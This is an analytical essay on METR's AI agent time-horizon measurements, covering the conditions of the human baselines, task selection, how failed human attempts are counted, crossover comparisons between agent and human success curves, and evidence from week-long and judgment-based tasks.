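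The two task suites had different rules on AI tools. RE-Bench baseliners could use them, which favoured people because it probably raised their scores and therefore the pass mark for agents. HCAST baseliners were not allowed to use some AI tools, and METR discarded attempts by people who used them. This put HCAST baseliners at a disadvantage compared with programmers who use AI at work.

Some critics think METR's control programs hold agents back. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* originally criticized METR for not testing models in Claude Code or Codex, the coding tools made by Anthropic and OpenAI. The post now includes a correction noting that METR had tested both and found no significant difference.

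### The choice of tasks

Agents can complete all the HCAST tasks by typing commands, and none of METR's tasks requires a mouse. This favours agents, which have been much weaker at work that depends on seeing a screen. METR reported in its January note on the limits of time horizons that agents' time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work. Kwa and colleagues checked the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the agent works. The average task had 3.2 of them, while writing a good research paper would have at least nine. On HCAST tasks of the same length, each additional kind of messiness lowered agents' success rate by about eight percentage points.

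Witkin points out that no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and argues that this should have been METR's main result. But messier tasks also tend to be longer, which explains some of the low success rate. The analysis covers only agents, so we can't tell whether people handle messy tasks any better.

Agents may also have seen some of the answers before. About a third of all HCAST tasks have public solutions, according to Witkin. He identified 35 of the 46 groups of related HCAST tasks in METR's original suite. Of those, eleven had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions.

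To test whether public solutions inflate agents' results, the HCAST contributor reran METR's analysis with only the private HCAST tasks and the very short SWAA tasks. This delayed the projected date for agents to reach a one-month time horizon by about half a year, or by two years if the trend used only models since GPT-4o. A METR researcher replied that results from so few tasks are very noisy. Public solutions could therefore have made agents look better, but they don't seem to explain most of the growth in time horizons.

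### Passing tests and producing usable work

METR's programs score people and agents the same way, but passing an automatic test doesn't mean the work is ready to use. In August 2025, METR tested this with 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The issues had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, or 1.3 hours on average. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

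METR then reviewed one of the agent's solutions for each of 15 issues. None was ready to merge into the project. Four had passed the maintainers' tests, but none of these included adequate tests of its own, and three had poor documentation. One of the four also had a fault in its main function that the maintainers' tests had missed. METR estimated that these four would take an average of 26 minutes to fix, about a third of the time the maintainers typically needed to do the work themselves.

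Four passing solutions is a small sample. Even if 30% of the agent's passing solutions were ready to merge, there would be about a one in four chance that none of these four would be. The two projects also have unusually strict standards, the agent used a basic control program, and newer models may do better.

Scoring by tests favours agents only if people's passing code is ready to use more often than agents' passing code, and METR didn't measure whether it is. In the smaller test on METR's own code, reviewers judged that three of the four contractors' solutions could be merged. That suggests people may have an advantage, but that test used different projects and standards.

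Replacing tests with human reviewers would create other problems. When METR's maintainers scored the same solutions to its own issues, their scores had a correlation of about 0.9, compared with only 0.5 to 0.6 for contractors. A fair comparison would need reviewers who know the code well and preferably don't know whether a person or an agent wrote each solution.

### Who took part

Witkin's broadest criticism is that METR's sample is too small and too narrow. METR recruited HCAST baseliners mainly through its employees' professional networks. The 286 successful attempts amount to about three per HCAST task, and many came from the same people. Witkin concludes that the results can't represent software engineers in general, and that no one can calculate proper confidence intervals for the human times.

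METR didn't comment on the article before publication, but its researchers have responded to similar criticisms. Rein told Filan that timing people picked at random would not be useful, because most would never do this sort of work. METR wants people who might be given such tasks in their jobs.

In its January note, METR accepts that the choice of people matters and that top engineers would be faster. But it argues that the growth trend is robust, because the tasks vary in length by a factor of about 10,000 and random errors in the human times had little effect. It also acknowledges that systematic errors in the estimated lengths of the longer tasks could distort the apparent speedup in progress in 2025.

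The sample is small partly because baselines take a lot of money and researcher time. A METR researcher replied to the HCAST contributor that METR had already spent more than $150,000 on baselines, and a commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat* put the work at several researcher-years.

These replies are a reasonable defence of the trend in agents' time horizons, since doubling every task length would leave that trend unchanged. They are a much weaker defence of the human success curve, because the share of people who succeed depends directly on who attempted each task and why they stopped.

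Witkin overstates the problem with confidence intervals. Researchers can account for repeated attempts by the same person if they resample people instead of attempts. This wouldn't correct for the bias from recruiting through one network, though, and the direction of that bias is unclear. METR's contacts may be more skilled than typical engineers, but less specialized than the people who would normally do these tasks.

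In the comments on Transformer, a reader argued that the METR graph must contain some useful information. Witkin replied that it shouldn't change anyone's views, except perhaps those of someone who doubted that AI was getting better at software engineering at all. Witkin's claim seems too strong, since the trend remained broadly similar without the estimated tasks.

### What METR reports about its human baselines

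*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, includes a checklist for human baselines. The checklist's questions apply just as well to software tasks.

| The checklist asks for | What is known about METR's baselines |
|---|---|
| Number of participants | 140 for all of HCAST, including tasks outside METR's original suite |
| Qualifications | About five years' relevant experience on average; most attended a top-100 university |
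| Recruitment | Mainly through METR employees' professional networks |
| Human performance | A success curve and the number of successes, but two different totals for attempts |
| Differences from the AI test | Kwa and colleagues describe the effects of pay, missing expertise and AI tools, but don't correct the success rate for them |
| Test conditions | Same environment as the agents, with recording and up to eight paid hours; restrictions on AI tools for HCAST but not RE-Bench |
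| Reason for using a different summary measure | Given: the geometric mean predicts agents' results better than the ordinary average |

METR does well by the standards of the field. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks that test models on images and text. Only 49 included a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the participants.

The most important missing figure is how many people failed for each reason. Kwa and colleagues attribute a "substantial fraction" of the failures to causes that wouldn't apply to AI, but they don't give a number. A fifth would require only a modest correction to the human success rates, while two-thirds would make those rates a poor measure of what skilled people can do.

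## What changes when failed human attempts are counted?

Agents' time horizons rise by roughly 30% to 50% when failed human attempts count towards task length, so leaving those attempts out makes the horizons too low. Random errors in the lengths of the longest tasks may make the best agents' horizons too high by a similar amount, so the two problems could largely cancel out.

Human failures affect agents' results because METR measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, and it calculates that length from successful human attempts alone. If a task takes people five hours but METR lists it as three, an agent that can do it gets too little credit.

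### A worked example

Suppose three people attempt a task. One finishes in 2 hours, another finishes in 4, and the third has not finished when their paid time ends after 8 hours. METR's usual method excludes the third attempt and takes the geometric mean of the other two times, which is 2.8 hours.

We can still use the third attempt, because we know the task would have taken that person more than 8 hours. Statisticians call such an attempt censored. The simplest way to include it is to assume a constant finishing rate, meaning that anyone still working has the same chance of finishing in the next hour, however long they have spent. The best estimate of the rate is the number of finishes divided by the total hours worked. Here that is 2 finishes in 14 hours, so the mean time to finish is 7 hours and the median is 7 × ln 2, or 4.9 hours.

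Part of the increase from 2.8 to 4.9 hours comes from using a different kind of average. The geometric mean under the same assumption is 3.9 hours, about 40% more than METR's figure of 2.8 hours.

A constant finishing rate isn't very realistic, since it implies that people are as likely to finish a day-long task in the first minute as in any later one. Korenblit compared three curves for how people's times vary on the same task. The Weibull curve, which includes a constant rate as a special case, fitted worst. A log-normal curve, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, fitted better. With the spread that METR estimates for baseliners' times, a log-normal curve gives a median of 4.7 hours in this example, so the choice of curve makes little difference.

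### Why early quitting breaks the correction

Both corrections assume that people who stop would have finished at the same rate as those who kept working. This assumption is reasonable when a time limit stops them, but it is often wrong when they choose to leave, as METR's pay scheme encouraged some to do.

The table gives the median time to finish if the first two people still take 2 and 4 hours but the third attempt ends differently.

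| Third person | Constant finishing rate | Log-normal times |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 2.1 hours | 2.8 hours |
| Gives up after 1 hour | 2.4 hours | 3.0 hours |
| Still working at 8 hours | 4.9 hours | 4.7 hours |
| Finishes after 20 hours | 6.0 hours | 5.4 hours |

If the third person would have needed 20 hours but realized this early and gave up after one, the correction would give 2.4 or 3.0 hours, barely more than ignoring the attempt would. People with the most work left have the most reason to quit, so the correction would often be too small.

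It can also be too large. Someone who gets bored and quits ten minutes before finishing is counted as someone who might have needed many more hours. Someone who lacks a required skill might never finish, and counting their attempt treats them as slow rather than unable to do the task.

### Why METR leaves failures out

Kwa and colleagues used only successes partly because collecting enough baselines was difficult, and partly because they wanted to exclude failures with causes that don't apply to AI models. If task length is supposed to mean the time needed by someone who can do the task, a failure by someone who can't is little evidence of that length.

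They accept that this makes agents look weaker, especially on long tasks, and say they may be underestimating how quickly agents improve. In its January note, METR confirmed that treating failed baselines as censored would raise its estimates of task length.

The bias is especially misleading when people fail for reasons that also affect agents. Suppose a task depends on a guess that one person in four gets right. The task's length would reflect only how long those people took to finish, even though agents might have the same chance of guessing right.

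A time limit adds to the problem because it cuts off the longest attempts. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes two imaginary tasks, one that takes people 1 to 10 hours and another that takes 1 to 100, with every time in each range equally likely. If people have only eight hours, the successful times look the same for both tasks, with a geometric mean of about 4 hours. Without the limit, the geometric means would be about 5 and 39 hours. With it, only the failure rates distinguish the tasks, at 22% for the first and 93% for the second.

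Few real tasks vary as much as the second one, but a time limit would still shrink the measured differences between task lengths. If people's times varied as much as METR estimates and everyone worked until they finished or reached eight hours, a 4-hour task would appear to take 3.1 hours and a 16-hour task 5.2 hours. An agent that progressed from 4-hour to 16-hour tasks would therefore seem to have improved much less than it had.

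### How much agents' horizons change

ErnestScribbler's reanalysis raised agents' time horizons by 28–47% by counting failed human baselines. It also widened the confidence intervals by 14%, but changed doubling times by less than 10%.

An increase of that size would raise Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon from 5 hours 20 minutes to between 6 hours 50 minutes and 7 hours 50 minutes, which is well within METR's confidence interval.

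Counting failed human attempts hardly changes the growth in agents' horizons, because it raises every agent's horizon by a fairly similar proportion. On METR's enlarged suite, horizons doubled about six and a half times between the first version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Even if counting failures raised GPT-4's horizon by 28% and Opus 4.5's by 47%, that would add only a fifth of a doubling. Kwa and colleagues likewise found that their trend changed little when they used only the fastest or only the slowest baseline to set each task's length.

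Any correction for failed attempts depends on how long the people who quit would have taken, which can't be determined from METR's timings. An increase of 28–47% is too small if most of them had a lot of work left, but too large if most lacked the necessary expertise and the measure is meant to describe people who can do the task.

### Errors that make the longest tasks look too long

Random errors in task length have the opposite effect on the strongest agents' 50% time horizons. In its March note, METR estimated that 80% of individual human times were accurate within a factor of about three, based on tasks that several people had completed, and that 80% of researchers' estimates were accurate within a factor of four, based on tasks estimated before anyone completed them. Korenblit assumed larger errors in the researchers' estimates, with only about 60% within a factor of three, but this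 made little difference to the results.

These errors make the longest tasks look too long even if the estimates are too low as often as they are too high. Suppose a suite has 30 tasks that really take 4 hours and 5 that take 16. If 80% of estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, and the rest are evenly split between too high and too low, one estimate in ten is more than four times too high. About three of the 4-hour tasks and two or three of the 16-hour tasks would then be listed at more than 16 hours. An agent that could do only the 4-hour tasks would seem to succeed at about half of the tasks listed as longest.

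METR tried two corrections. When it capped every task length at eight hours, recent agents' 50% time horizons fell by 10–15%. It also added extra random error to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to lengths with no error. This reduced Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, but made little difference for models before Opus 4.5.

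The second correction is very rough. Adding about as much error as the data already contain sometimes left Opus 4.6's horizon unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%. METR estimates that the correction reduces the leading models' horizons by about 30% overall, but it can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. The reduction also depends on the success curve, and was only 6% when METR gave all agents the same slope. Using the same slope gave a lower horizon before the correction but a similar one after it, 7 hours 51 minutes.

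METR's corrections don't account for failed baselines. If we raise Opus 4.6's corrected horizon by ErnestScribbler's 28–47%, it becomes about 10–11 hours, close to the original 12. With METR's full range of uncertainty, it could be 6 to 18 hours. This calculation is crude, because the two corrections may affect different tasks and the increase from counting failures may differ for Opus 4.6.

Human failures also add random error to METR's estimates of task length, because METR has fewer times to average. With three successful baselines, 80% of the estimated lengths would be within a factor of about 1.8 of the true length. But on METR's curve, people succeed at four-hour tasks only 37% of the time, so four attempts have a 53% chance of producing at most one success. For 30-minute tasks, that chance is 13%.

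METR calculates its confidence intervals as if all the listed task lengths were exact. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* makes the same simplification and describes the resulting intervals as too narrow.

### Tasks without a valid human time

Nguyen and Fithian trace 29% of the task lengths, about 66 of 228, to experts' estimates. Of the tasks of eight hours or more, 84% have estimated lengths, compared with about a fifth of the shorter ones.

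Kwa and colleagues report that the estimates draw on trial runs that didn't follow strict baseline conditions and on how long people took to complete similar tasks. Using similar tasks could carry the bias from counting only successes into the estimates.

Failed attempts can at least set a lower limit on how long a task takes. If half of people could finish a task within eight hours, the chance that four people would all fail to finish in that time would be only one in 16. Four failed attempts of eight hours each would therefore be good evidence that the task takes longer, but much weaker evidence if each person had quit after an hour.

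The HCAST contributor suspects that baselines understate the length of easier tasks and estimates overstate the length of harder ones. Together, these errors would make the gap between easier and harder tasks look too wide and exaggerate how fast agents are improving. Kwa and colleagues expect leaving out failures to have the opposite effect, so it isn't clear whether errors in task length make progress look too fast or too slow.

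### Effects on the human success curve

Human failures change both the success rate and the task length on the human success curve, because both come from the same attempts. In the worked example, METR's data would list the task as 2.8 hours long, with a success rate of two-thirds. If the third person had carried on and finished after 20 hours, it would list the task as 5.4 hours long, with a success rate of 100%. When an agent gives up, its success rate falls but the task length stays the same.

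If people's 50% time horizon rose by the same 28–47% as agents' horizons, it would go from 90 minutes to about two hours. The human curve would probably also be less steep, because counting failures should raise the estimated lengths of long tasks more than those of short ones. For example, if METR's four-hour tasks really take six hours and its five-minute tasks don't change, the log-odds of success would fall by about 0.35 with each doubling of task length, instead of 0.39.

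Agents' curves would also become less steep, since they use the same task lengths. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* notes that, for the same reason, comparing agents with the human curve doesn't remove errors in those lengths. The errors can change the task length at which the two curves cross, but not who succeeds more often on a particular task.

Tasks that no baseliner solved are a more serious problem for the comparison, because leaving them out of the human curve would overstate human success rates, especially on long tasks. The table shows the size of this overstatement, assuming that four people attempt each task and that METR's fitted curve gives their true chance of success.

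| Task length | Success rate on all tasks | Success rate on tasks that at least one of the four people solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours | 50% | 53% |
| 4 hours | 37% | 44% |
| 8 hours | 28% | 38% |
| 16 hours | 21% | 34% |

The rate in the last column can never fall below 25%, because every task in it has at least one success in four attempts. A success rate of 28% on the solved eight-hour tasks could therefore mean that people succeed in only 7% or 8% of attempts when unsolved tasks are included. Because agents' failures still count on tasks they never solve, leaving out the tasks people never solve would by itself make the human success rate appear to fall more slowly than agents'.

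Including the unsolved tasks avoids this bias, but their positions on the curve then depend on time estimates that can easily be wrong by a factor of four. An eight-hour task could be counted as a two-hour or 32-hour task, lowering the human success rate at the wrong length.

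## At what task lengths do agents now succeed more often than people?

By February 2026, the best agent METR had measured succeeded more often than METR's human baseliners at every task length in its suite, from seconds to about 30 hours. The lead is large on tasks of up to about four hours, but at eight hours and beyond the comparison relies on hardly any human data. On work that requires judgment, agents still fell short of experienced staff in late 2026.

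### Where the two curves cross

A 50% time horizon measures an agent against a fixed 50% success rate, which METR's human baseliners reach only on tasks of up to about an hour and a half. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore proposes comparing each agent's success curve with METR's human curve and finding the task length at which the two cross. The agent succeeds more often than people on tasks shorter than this crossover length, and less often on longer tasks.

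METR's curves are straight lines if we plot the log-odds of success against the logarithm of task length:

log-odds of success = a + b × log₂(t)

Here t is the task length in minutes, a is the log-odds at one minute, and b is the slope. The lines meet where:

log₂(crossover length) = (a for people − a for the agent) / (b for the agent − b for people)

For people, a is 2.55 and b is −0.39. For GPT-5, which METR measured in August 2025, a is 4.1 and b is −0.58. The formula gives −1.55 / −0.19, or about 8.16, so the two success rates are equal at 2 to the power 8.16, or 286 minutes. The post's unrounded values give 269 minutes, so GPT-5 succeeded more often than the baseliners on tasks shorter than about four and a half hours and less often on longer ones.

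GPT-5 succeeds on 78% of 30-minute tasks, and people succeed on 65%. On 16-hour tasks, the rounded rates are 16% for GPT-5 and 21% for people. If we extend the two curves to any length, people's lead stays below six percentage points. To have a good chance of detecting a five-point difference, METR would need roughly 500 human attempts at 16-hour tasks, nearly as many as the 563 it collected for the whole of HCAST.

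The crossover length is also imprecise. GPT-5's crossover would be 2.8 hours if people's slope were −0.37 instead of −0.39, and 9.3 hours if it were −0.41. The task lengths could be wrong too. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between baseliners would change time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This error would move both curves together, so a crossover listed at 4.5 hours could actually be at about 2 or 10 hours.

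The post reports that crossover lengths doubled every 1.9 months, while 50% time horizons doubled every 7 months over the same period. Most of the difference comes from how the crossover length is calculated, not from faster progress. Suppose every agent has GPT-5's slope and only the 50% time horizon improves. Each doubling of the horizon then raises a by 0.58, which the formula divides by 0.19, so the crossover length doubles about three times. A horizon that doubles every 7 months would therefore give a crossover length that doubles every 2.3 months.

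The post also argues that the crossover length should become infinite at some date, because the two curves stop crossing once an agent's slope matches people's. Fitting the crossover lengths with a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date put that date around the middle of 2026. Extrapolating the agents' slopes instead gave about 2029, with a wide margin of error. The slopes were very noisy, and if agents share one slope, as METR's best-predicting model assumes, the slopes have no trend to extrapolate.

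### The 444-billion-minute result

The next agent METR measured, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, seemed to confirm the prediction early. It had a crossover length of 440 minutes when METR added it to its results in November 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added a month later, had a crossover length of 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. On METR's curve, people would succeed at tasks that long about four times in a million.

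The two curves are almost parallel, so a small change in slope moves the crossing point a long way. Opus 4.5 had a slope of −0.40, and the post gives people's slope as −0.39 in one place and −0.38 in another. Using Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, the formula gives a crossover of about 130,000 years with −0.38 and about 650,000 times the age of the universe with −0.39. The post warns against taking the figure literally.

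The result supports a more modest claim, that on these fits Opus 4.5 was ahead of the baseliners at every length METR had tested. Even that depends on how strong the baseliners are. The post also includes a comparison with a stronger, hypothetical group of people who succeed at 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, but do no better than METR's baseliners on one-minute tasks. Against this group, Opus 4.5's crossover falls to 36 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's falls from 440 minutes to 39, which puts it slightly ahead of Opus 4.5.

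### The correction of March 2026

Some of Opus 4.5's gentle slope came from a mistaken penalty in METR's method. The penalty grew with the square of the slope, so a steep curve was chosen only if it fit noticeably better than a shallow one. METR reports that removing the penalty lowered recent agents' 50% time horizons by up to 20%.

The 444-billion-minute figure dates from before the correction. METR added Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025 and corrected the mistake on 3 March 2026, according to its update log. The post uses a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Opus 4.5, essentially the figure that Filan quoted in early January.

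The correction makes little difference for GPT-5. If its slope were −0.62 instead of −0.58 and its 50% time horizon stayed the same, its crossover would move by less than an hour. Assuming a slope of −0.38 for people, the same change of 0.04 would cut Opus 4.5's crossover from billions of minutes to about 180,000 minutes (3,000 hours). If METR used the same penalty when it fitted the human curve, people's slope should be steeper too, and the correction would affect the crossover less.

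Even with the mistake corrected, the crossover length isn't usable. METR's corrected results for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, imply a slope of about −0.41, so this curve too is nearly parallel to people's and crosses it at an absurd length. The slope is gentle partly because the model failed a few very easy tasks. When METR removed those failures, the new horizons implied a crossover between 100 and 200 hours.

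### Success rates from five minutes to 30 hours

Comparing success rates at particular task lengths is more informative, with a slope that doesn't depend on one agent's mistakes. With METR's single slope for all agents, Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon is about 8 hours 20 minutes, compared with 12 hours when it has its own slope. The table uses the shared slope for Opus 4.6 and the post's values for GPT-5.

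| Task length | People | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 84% | 94% | 98% |
| 30 minutes | 65% | 78% | 91% |
| 1.5 hours | 50% | 58% | 81% |
| 4 hours | 37% | 38% | 65% |
| 8 hours | 28% | 26% | 51% |
| 16 hours | 21% | 16% | 37% |
| 30 hours | 16% | 10% | 26% |

The columns for people and GPT-5 come from METR's original suite and the column for Opus 4.6 comes from the enlarged one, so small differences mean little. But Opus 4.6 leads by 28 percentage points at four hours and 23 at eight. Its results on private tasks alone give a success rate of about 43% at eight hours, still well above 28%.

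To match agents on four-hour tasks, people would need a success rate of 65%, so 44% of their failed attempts would have to succeed under better conditions. Some of those attempts failed because of bad incentives or mismatched expertise, but 44% is a large share to explain that way. On eight-hour tasks, only about a third of the failures would have to become successes. That could easily happen, since METR usually stopped paying people after eight hours and some of them may have needed longer.

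Opus 4.6 would succeed more often than the post's stronger group, who succeed at half of 16-hour tasks, on tasks of up to about five hours. So we can be fairly confident that it leads on tasks of an hour or two, but not on day-long tasks.

An agent's success rate on the longest tasks can also be estimated without fitting a curve to its results. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, counts 19 software engineering tasks in the suite with estimated lengths of more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four that it solved reliably. If METR ran each task six times and Opus 4.6 never failed those four, its average success rate on the 19 tasks was between 30% and 65%. METR's human curve is at 28% for eight-hour tasks and falls for longer ones, so even the low end of the agent's range is slightly above the human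 rate.

The 28% human success rate is the weak point in this check. Most of these tasks have estimated lengths and no successful human baselines, so the rate is predicted from how people did on shorter tasks.

### Week-long tasks in late 2026

Opus 4.6 was already close to the limit of what the suite could measure. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra, although the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours. METR issued its warning about measurements above 16 hours in May 2026, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The agents released since then are stronger, and the old tasks can't distinguish well between them.

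METR's November 2026 update adds much longer tasks. In it, Kinniment and colleagues examine public models' abilities relevant to speeding up AI research, and their title describes these abilities as "getting harder to measure".

Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that agents such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. The one-week figure is third-hand but plausible, since a task length of 12 hours in February would reach 40 hours in August at that rate.

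If GPT-6 Astra's 50% time horizon is a 40-hour working week, it succeeds at about half of tasks that long. Extending METR's human curve to 40 hours gives people a 14% success rate. By these estimates, the agent is more than three times as likely to succeed.

That comparison deserves very little weight. Nobody has tested people on METR's original tasks under conditions that would let them finish 40 hours of work, and press accounts of the update give no human success rates for the new tasks. According to Newsroom America, METR estimated how long the new tasks would take people. These estimates are enough to plot the tasks by length, but they don't measure how many people would fail.

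*TasteVal* provides the better evidence that agents can compete with people over a week. In its experiments on AI research, experts worked for a median of 67 hours, and Claude Opus 5.5 did better on average than the best of them. The tasks had continuous scores, so they don't give a crossover length, and they covered only choosing and interpreting experiments.

### Work without an automatic score

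All of these comparisons use tasks that a program can score. METR's November update also includes tasks that need human judges, and agents did much worse on them. Newsroom America, summarizing MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

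Newer models are getting better at designing evaluations. The same article reports that METR rates Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this task, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". That rating is hard to reconcile with none of the designs being useful, and Faisal's article says that no model clears the bar. The best models are probably near METR's standard for this kind of work but not clearly past it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

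Epoch AI ran a similar test on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. In October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65% of the criteria on average.

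*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, including the two newest leaders. None met the standard for an employee on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor on one task, analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

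We can't plot these scores on a success curve. A score of 82% means the work met 82% of the criteria, and work that meets most of the criteria can still be unusable. The standard is also fixed, and we don't know how often Epoch's employees would meet it if their work were graded the same way.

Still, Epoch's results are consistent with METR's. METR's baseliners are skilled people new to the project, and agents now beat them on tasks with a clear right answer. Agents don't meet Epoch's standard, which is what it expects from people who know the organization and its work. The two tests differ in both the kind of task and the kind of person, so we can't tell which difference matters more.

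Companies' internal data suggest the same. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on real tasks set by its employees than on METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that, at 80% success, estimates of METR's time horizons are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

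Naam inferred the METR figures from the models' scores on Epoch's index, so his ratios don't compare two measurements. They also don't include human success rates. On METR's curve, the baseliners have an 80% horizon of only about eight minutes, so an agent with a short 80% horizon may still do better than a newcomer would. To know whether it does better than OpenAI's employees, we would need their success rate on the same tasks, including the ones they abandon.

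### Weeks and months

The formula used in the crossover method can be extrapolated to any task length. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* extends METR's human curve to one-month tasks and gets a success rate of about 3%. On that basis, the post argues that an agent shouldn't need to succeed on 50% or 80% of month-long tasks to count as human-level.

The 3% is right for a calendar month, which has about 43,000 minutes including nights and weekends. But task length counts only time spent working, and a month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 10,000 minutes. At that length, the same curve gives a success rate of about 7%, and the shared-slope curve for Opus 4.6 gives about 8%. The two curves cross at around 260 hours.

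None of these numbers is evidence of how often people would succeed at month-long work if they had the whole month and a normal salary. The longest task in the suite is about 30 hours, and METR usually paid people for at most eight hours. Nobody could finish 167 hours of work under those rules, so the true success rate would be close to zero.

The estimated human success rate also depends on the choice of formula. The Weibull curve with Hamilton's k of 0.37 fits people's results on METR's tasks about as well as the logistic curve, but at 167 hours it gives a success rate of 2% instead of 7%. A constant hazard rate would give practically zero.

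Longer tasks in METR's suite are also harder. Replying to comments on the post, its author argued that a month-long task on METR's trend might be more like proving a tricky theorem than doing a month of routine programming. Most month-long jobs are not like that, since few companies would plan their work by the month if 93% of those jobs failed.

Cotra suggests that long projects differ in kind from short tasks because they are easier to divide among people. Several people can't usefully debug one failing test together, because each step depends on the last. An eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, is a little easier to divide, but its parts keep affecting one another. A month-long project often benefits from having a design document and being split into pieces for different people. Cotra suspects that many large software projects are collections of tasks that take a few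 weeks each.

When a project is split into pieces, a failed piece can delay the project instead of ending it. Suppose a month's work consists of 20 eight-hour pieces, and a person succeeds at each with METR's 28% probability. The chance of getting all 20 right the first time is about one in 100 billion. But if someone notices each failure and the person can try again with the same chance of success, each piece takes 3.6 attempts on average, and the project takes about 71 working days instead of 20. Whether finishing that late counts as success depends on the deadline, and METR's curve doesn't measure success against deadlines of this kind.

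The same reasoning applies to agents, whose attempts are much cheaper. Cotra argues that if projects can be divided cleanly enough, agents that consistently complete 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. She doubts this will fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project they are working on. Dividing a six-month project so precisely that nobody needs that understanding might itself be a two-month task.

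Agents have already completed some software projects that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra mentions a web browser, a C compiler and the conversion of a large game to a new platform. The results were imperfect, and the goals were unusually well specified. There is also no count of failed attempts, so these examples don't show how often agents succeed at such projects.

One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring a task's difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, instead of the hours one person would need. A project that divides easily would then count as fairly short, however many hours of work it contains, while a hard conjecture that takes a mathematician a year of thought would still count as long.
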